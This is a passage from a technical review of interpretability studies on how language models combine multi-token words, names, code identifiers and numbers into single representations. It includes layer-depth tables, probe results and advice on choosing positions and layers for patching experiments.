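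Words with more pieces need more layers. Busigin and Pinter found that the middle pieces pass information from the first piece to the last. They repeated the measurements on twelve models and found the same two stages in all of them, but at different depths. The table gives the first layer at which copying the last piece's whole vector closes at least 80% of the gap.

| Model | Number of layers | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
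|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7B | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT 6.7B | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

The difference corresponds to how the models encode position. GPT-2 and OPT add a learned vector for each absolute position, while the first four models in the table use rotary encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens. Busigin and Pinter suspect that this makes the previous piece easier to find, but they haven't tested the idea.

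The study relies on words that have a single token to compare with. Rare words, technical terms and most long names don't have one, so the study can't show whether models rebuild them in the same way.

### How a piece finds its partner

A model's weights alone reveal part of how attention picks out the right pieces. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, examined the first attention layer of the smallest GPT-2 without running any text through it. They split the score that position i gives to position j into six terms:

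```
s_ij = ( e_i·W·e_j + p_i·W·p_j + p_i·W·e_j + e_i·W·p_j ) / (σ_i σ_j)
       + ( b·e_j + b·p_j ) / σ_j
```

The e's are token embeddings, the p's are position vectors, and W and b come from the head's weights. The σ's come from the rescaling before the attention step. Apart from the rescaling, the first term depends only on the two tokens, so the researchers could calculate it for any pair in the vocabulary.

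For the current token `iens`, one head gave its highest score out of all 50,257 tokens to `␣sap` and its second highest to `Al`, which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". Across the vocabulary, this head's scores distinguished token pairs that are common in real text from other pairs, with an AUROC of 0.88. The terms that depend only on position favour nearby tokens, so combined with these scores they direct attention to a related token a short distance back.

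This head also pairs `␣Jackson` with `␣Peter` and `␣Michael`, so it responds to familiar names as well as split words. Kamoda and colleagues suggest that one layer may capture the main mechanism in such a small model. In the larger GPT-2 models that Busigin and Pinter tested, the first two layers closed only 2.3% of the gap, so a model can attend to the right piece long before it has rebuilt the word.

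### What happens to the pieces

Once the last piece represents the whole word, the individual pieces become harder to detect at that position. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to identify the current token and its neighbours from a single vector. At most positions, the probes could identify the current and previous tokens even after the early layers. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, their accuracy dropped sharply. Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure.

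"Erasure" may be too strong a word, because a linear probe can miss information that has changed form. In the Patchscopes experiment, the model often reproduced all the pieces of a word from the vector at its last token. A linear probe may therefore fail to find the token "he" in the vector at `astern` even though the vector still contains the whole word, which the model can use to spell it.

Feucht and colleagues also tried to use erasure to list the units that a model treats as words. They scored each sequence of tokens by how much the probes' confidence in its tokens fell between layers 1 and 9, and subtracted any drop for tokens outside the sequence. On 500 Wikipedia articles, the method found about 1,800 sequences in Llama 2 7B, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names, but it missed more than 98% of all such words in the articles. In Llama 3 8B, only 5% of the sequences were words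 or names. Erasure is therefore a poor way to detect word boundaries, even if the effect is clear on average.

The earlier pieces of a word remain available at their own positions, and the model uses them when it has to copy exactly. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found two kinds of attention heads for copying. Llama 2 7B splits "windowpane" into `window · p · ane`. Just before the model repeats the word, some heads attend mainly to `window`, the next token to write, while others attend to `ane`, where the vector represents the whole word.

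When the researchers disabled the first kind, the model could no longer copy random tokens, but it could still translate words and give synonyms. Disabling the second kind hurt translation and synonyms but not exact copying. The results were similar in Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B but less clear in Pythia. So these models themselves retrieve a word's meaning from its last piece, though not always its spelling.

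### Words from single characters

Models can often still answer questions split into single characters, as *Broken Tokens?* found, and Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, examined whether they do so by rebuilding the normal tokens. At every character and layer, they listed the five vocabulary entries whose embeddings matched the vector best. The recovery score is the share of the question's normal tokens that appear anywhere in these lists. These are the results for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions:

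| Model | Accuracy, normal tokens | Change with single characters (points) | Best recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | −3.5 | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.6% | −2.3 | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6% | −35.8 | 69.9% |

All three models recover many of the tokens, but the share recovered doesn't predict which model loses the least accuracy. Qwen loses the least even though it recovers the fewest tokens. Within a model family, however, larger models tend to recover more tokens in early layers and lose less accuracy.

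To test whether the models use the recovered words, Yang and colleagues removed each one from the vectors at its own characters:

```
h  ←  h − (h · w) w
```

Here w is the output vector for the normal token. If w has length 1, this removes everything in h that points in the token's direction. Accuracy fell substantially when the removal started in the early layers where words first appear, but hardly at all when it started late. In Llama, only about a quarter of the tokens were recoverable in the early layers, yet removing them already caused much of the drop in accuracy.

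Starting earlier also removes the word in more layers, so we would expect some of this difference anyway. A second intervention supports the same account. When the researchers stopped characters of the same token from attending to each other in the first five layers, recovery scores fell in all three models. Accuracy also fell far more when this masking began early than when it began late. This fits the attention stage that Busigin and Pinter found for larger pieces.

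### Names in code

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether models rebuild identifiers such as `sortedLst` in this way, but there is some indirect evidence. The sequences that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B include chunks of code, and Li and colleagues found that vectors in the middle layers stayed similar when programs were reformatted under most naming and spacing rules. In the copying study, Llama 3 8B without its exact-copying heads rewrote a Python loop as a shorter expression with the same meaning, though this is a single example and involves a whole passage rather than one name.

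Models may rebuild the names in code differently from ordinary words. "Northeastern" occurs in many texts, while a programmer may have invented `getUserDetails` for one file, so the model may have no stored representation of the name. The name's pieces are also words, and their meanings add up to the meaning of the whole. Because code requires exact spelling, a model that needs to repeat a variable name may rely on the vectors at all of the name's pieces, even if the last one represents what the variable is for.

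A researcher could adapt the patching test suggested earlier for closing brackets by copying the vector at the last token of the variable's name, one layer at a time. Asking the model to describe the variable would test meaning separately from spelling.

### Numbers with several tokens

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested this directly for numbers in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*. They inserted numbers of two to six tokens into news text and tried to recover every token from the vector at the last one. Their probes, which look for wave patterns like those described earlier, recovered the second-to-last token almost perfectly, but accuracy fell for tokens further back.

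This looks like the opposite of token erasure, but the two studies aren't directly comparable because they used different kinds of probes, and Feucht and colleagues excluded number-related names such as dates and amounts from their named-entity tests. A difference would make sense because a model can replace the pieces of "northeastern" with a familiar word, whereas it has probably never seen most long numbers and needs every digit to calculate with them.

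Other studies also read a number's size at its last token. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) read it at the last digit in Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. The value was readable from the first layer onward, though slightly less so in late layers. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) trained probes at the same position to predict a number's logarithm. But an approximate size is easier to represent than a full set of digits.

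### Choosing the position and layer

A good place to start studying a multi-token unit is the vector at its last piece, after the early layers. In the rotary models tested, representations of words with up to four pieces had mostly formed by layer 6. In GPT-2 XL and BLOOM, representations of four-piece words took until layer 17 to form. The last layers are a poor choice because the vector there increasingly represents the next token.

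A patch at the first layers has to cover all of a word's pieces, because the last piece hasn't yet received information from the others. In later layers, a patch at the last piece can change the word's meaning while the original spelling remains available at the earlier positions. If the task involves copying or spelling, the researcher should patch those positions too.

The causal evidence for this rule comes mostly from English words in models with up to 9 billion parameters, and the most detailed evidence covers only words that also have their own token. For long numbers, the evidence that the last piece contains the others comes from probes. For identifiers, the rule is only a reasonable starting point. In both cases, reading each piece separately as well would show whether the last one contains the whole unit.
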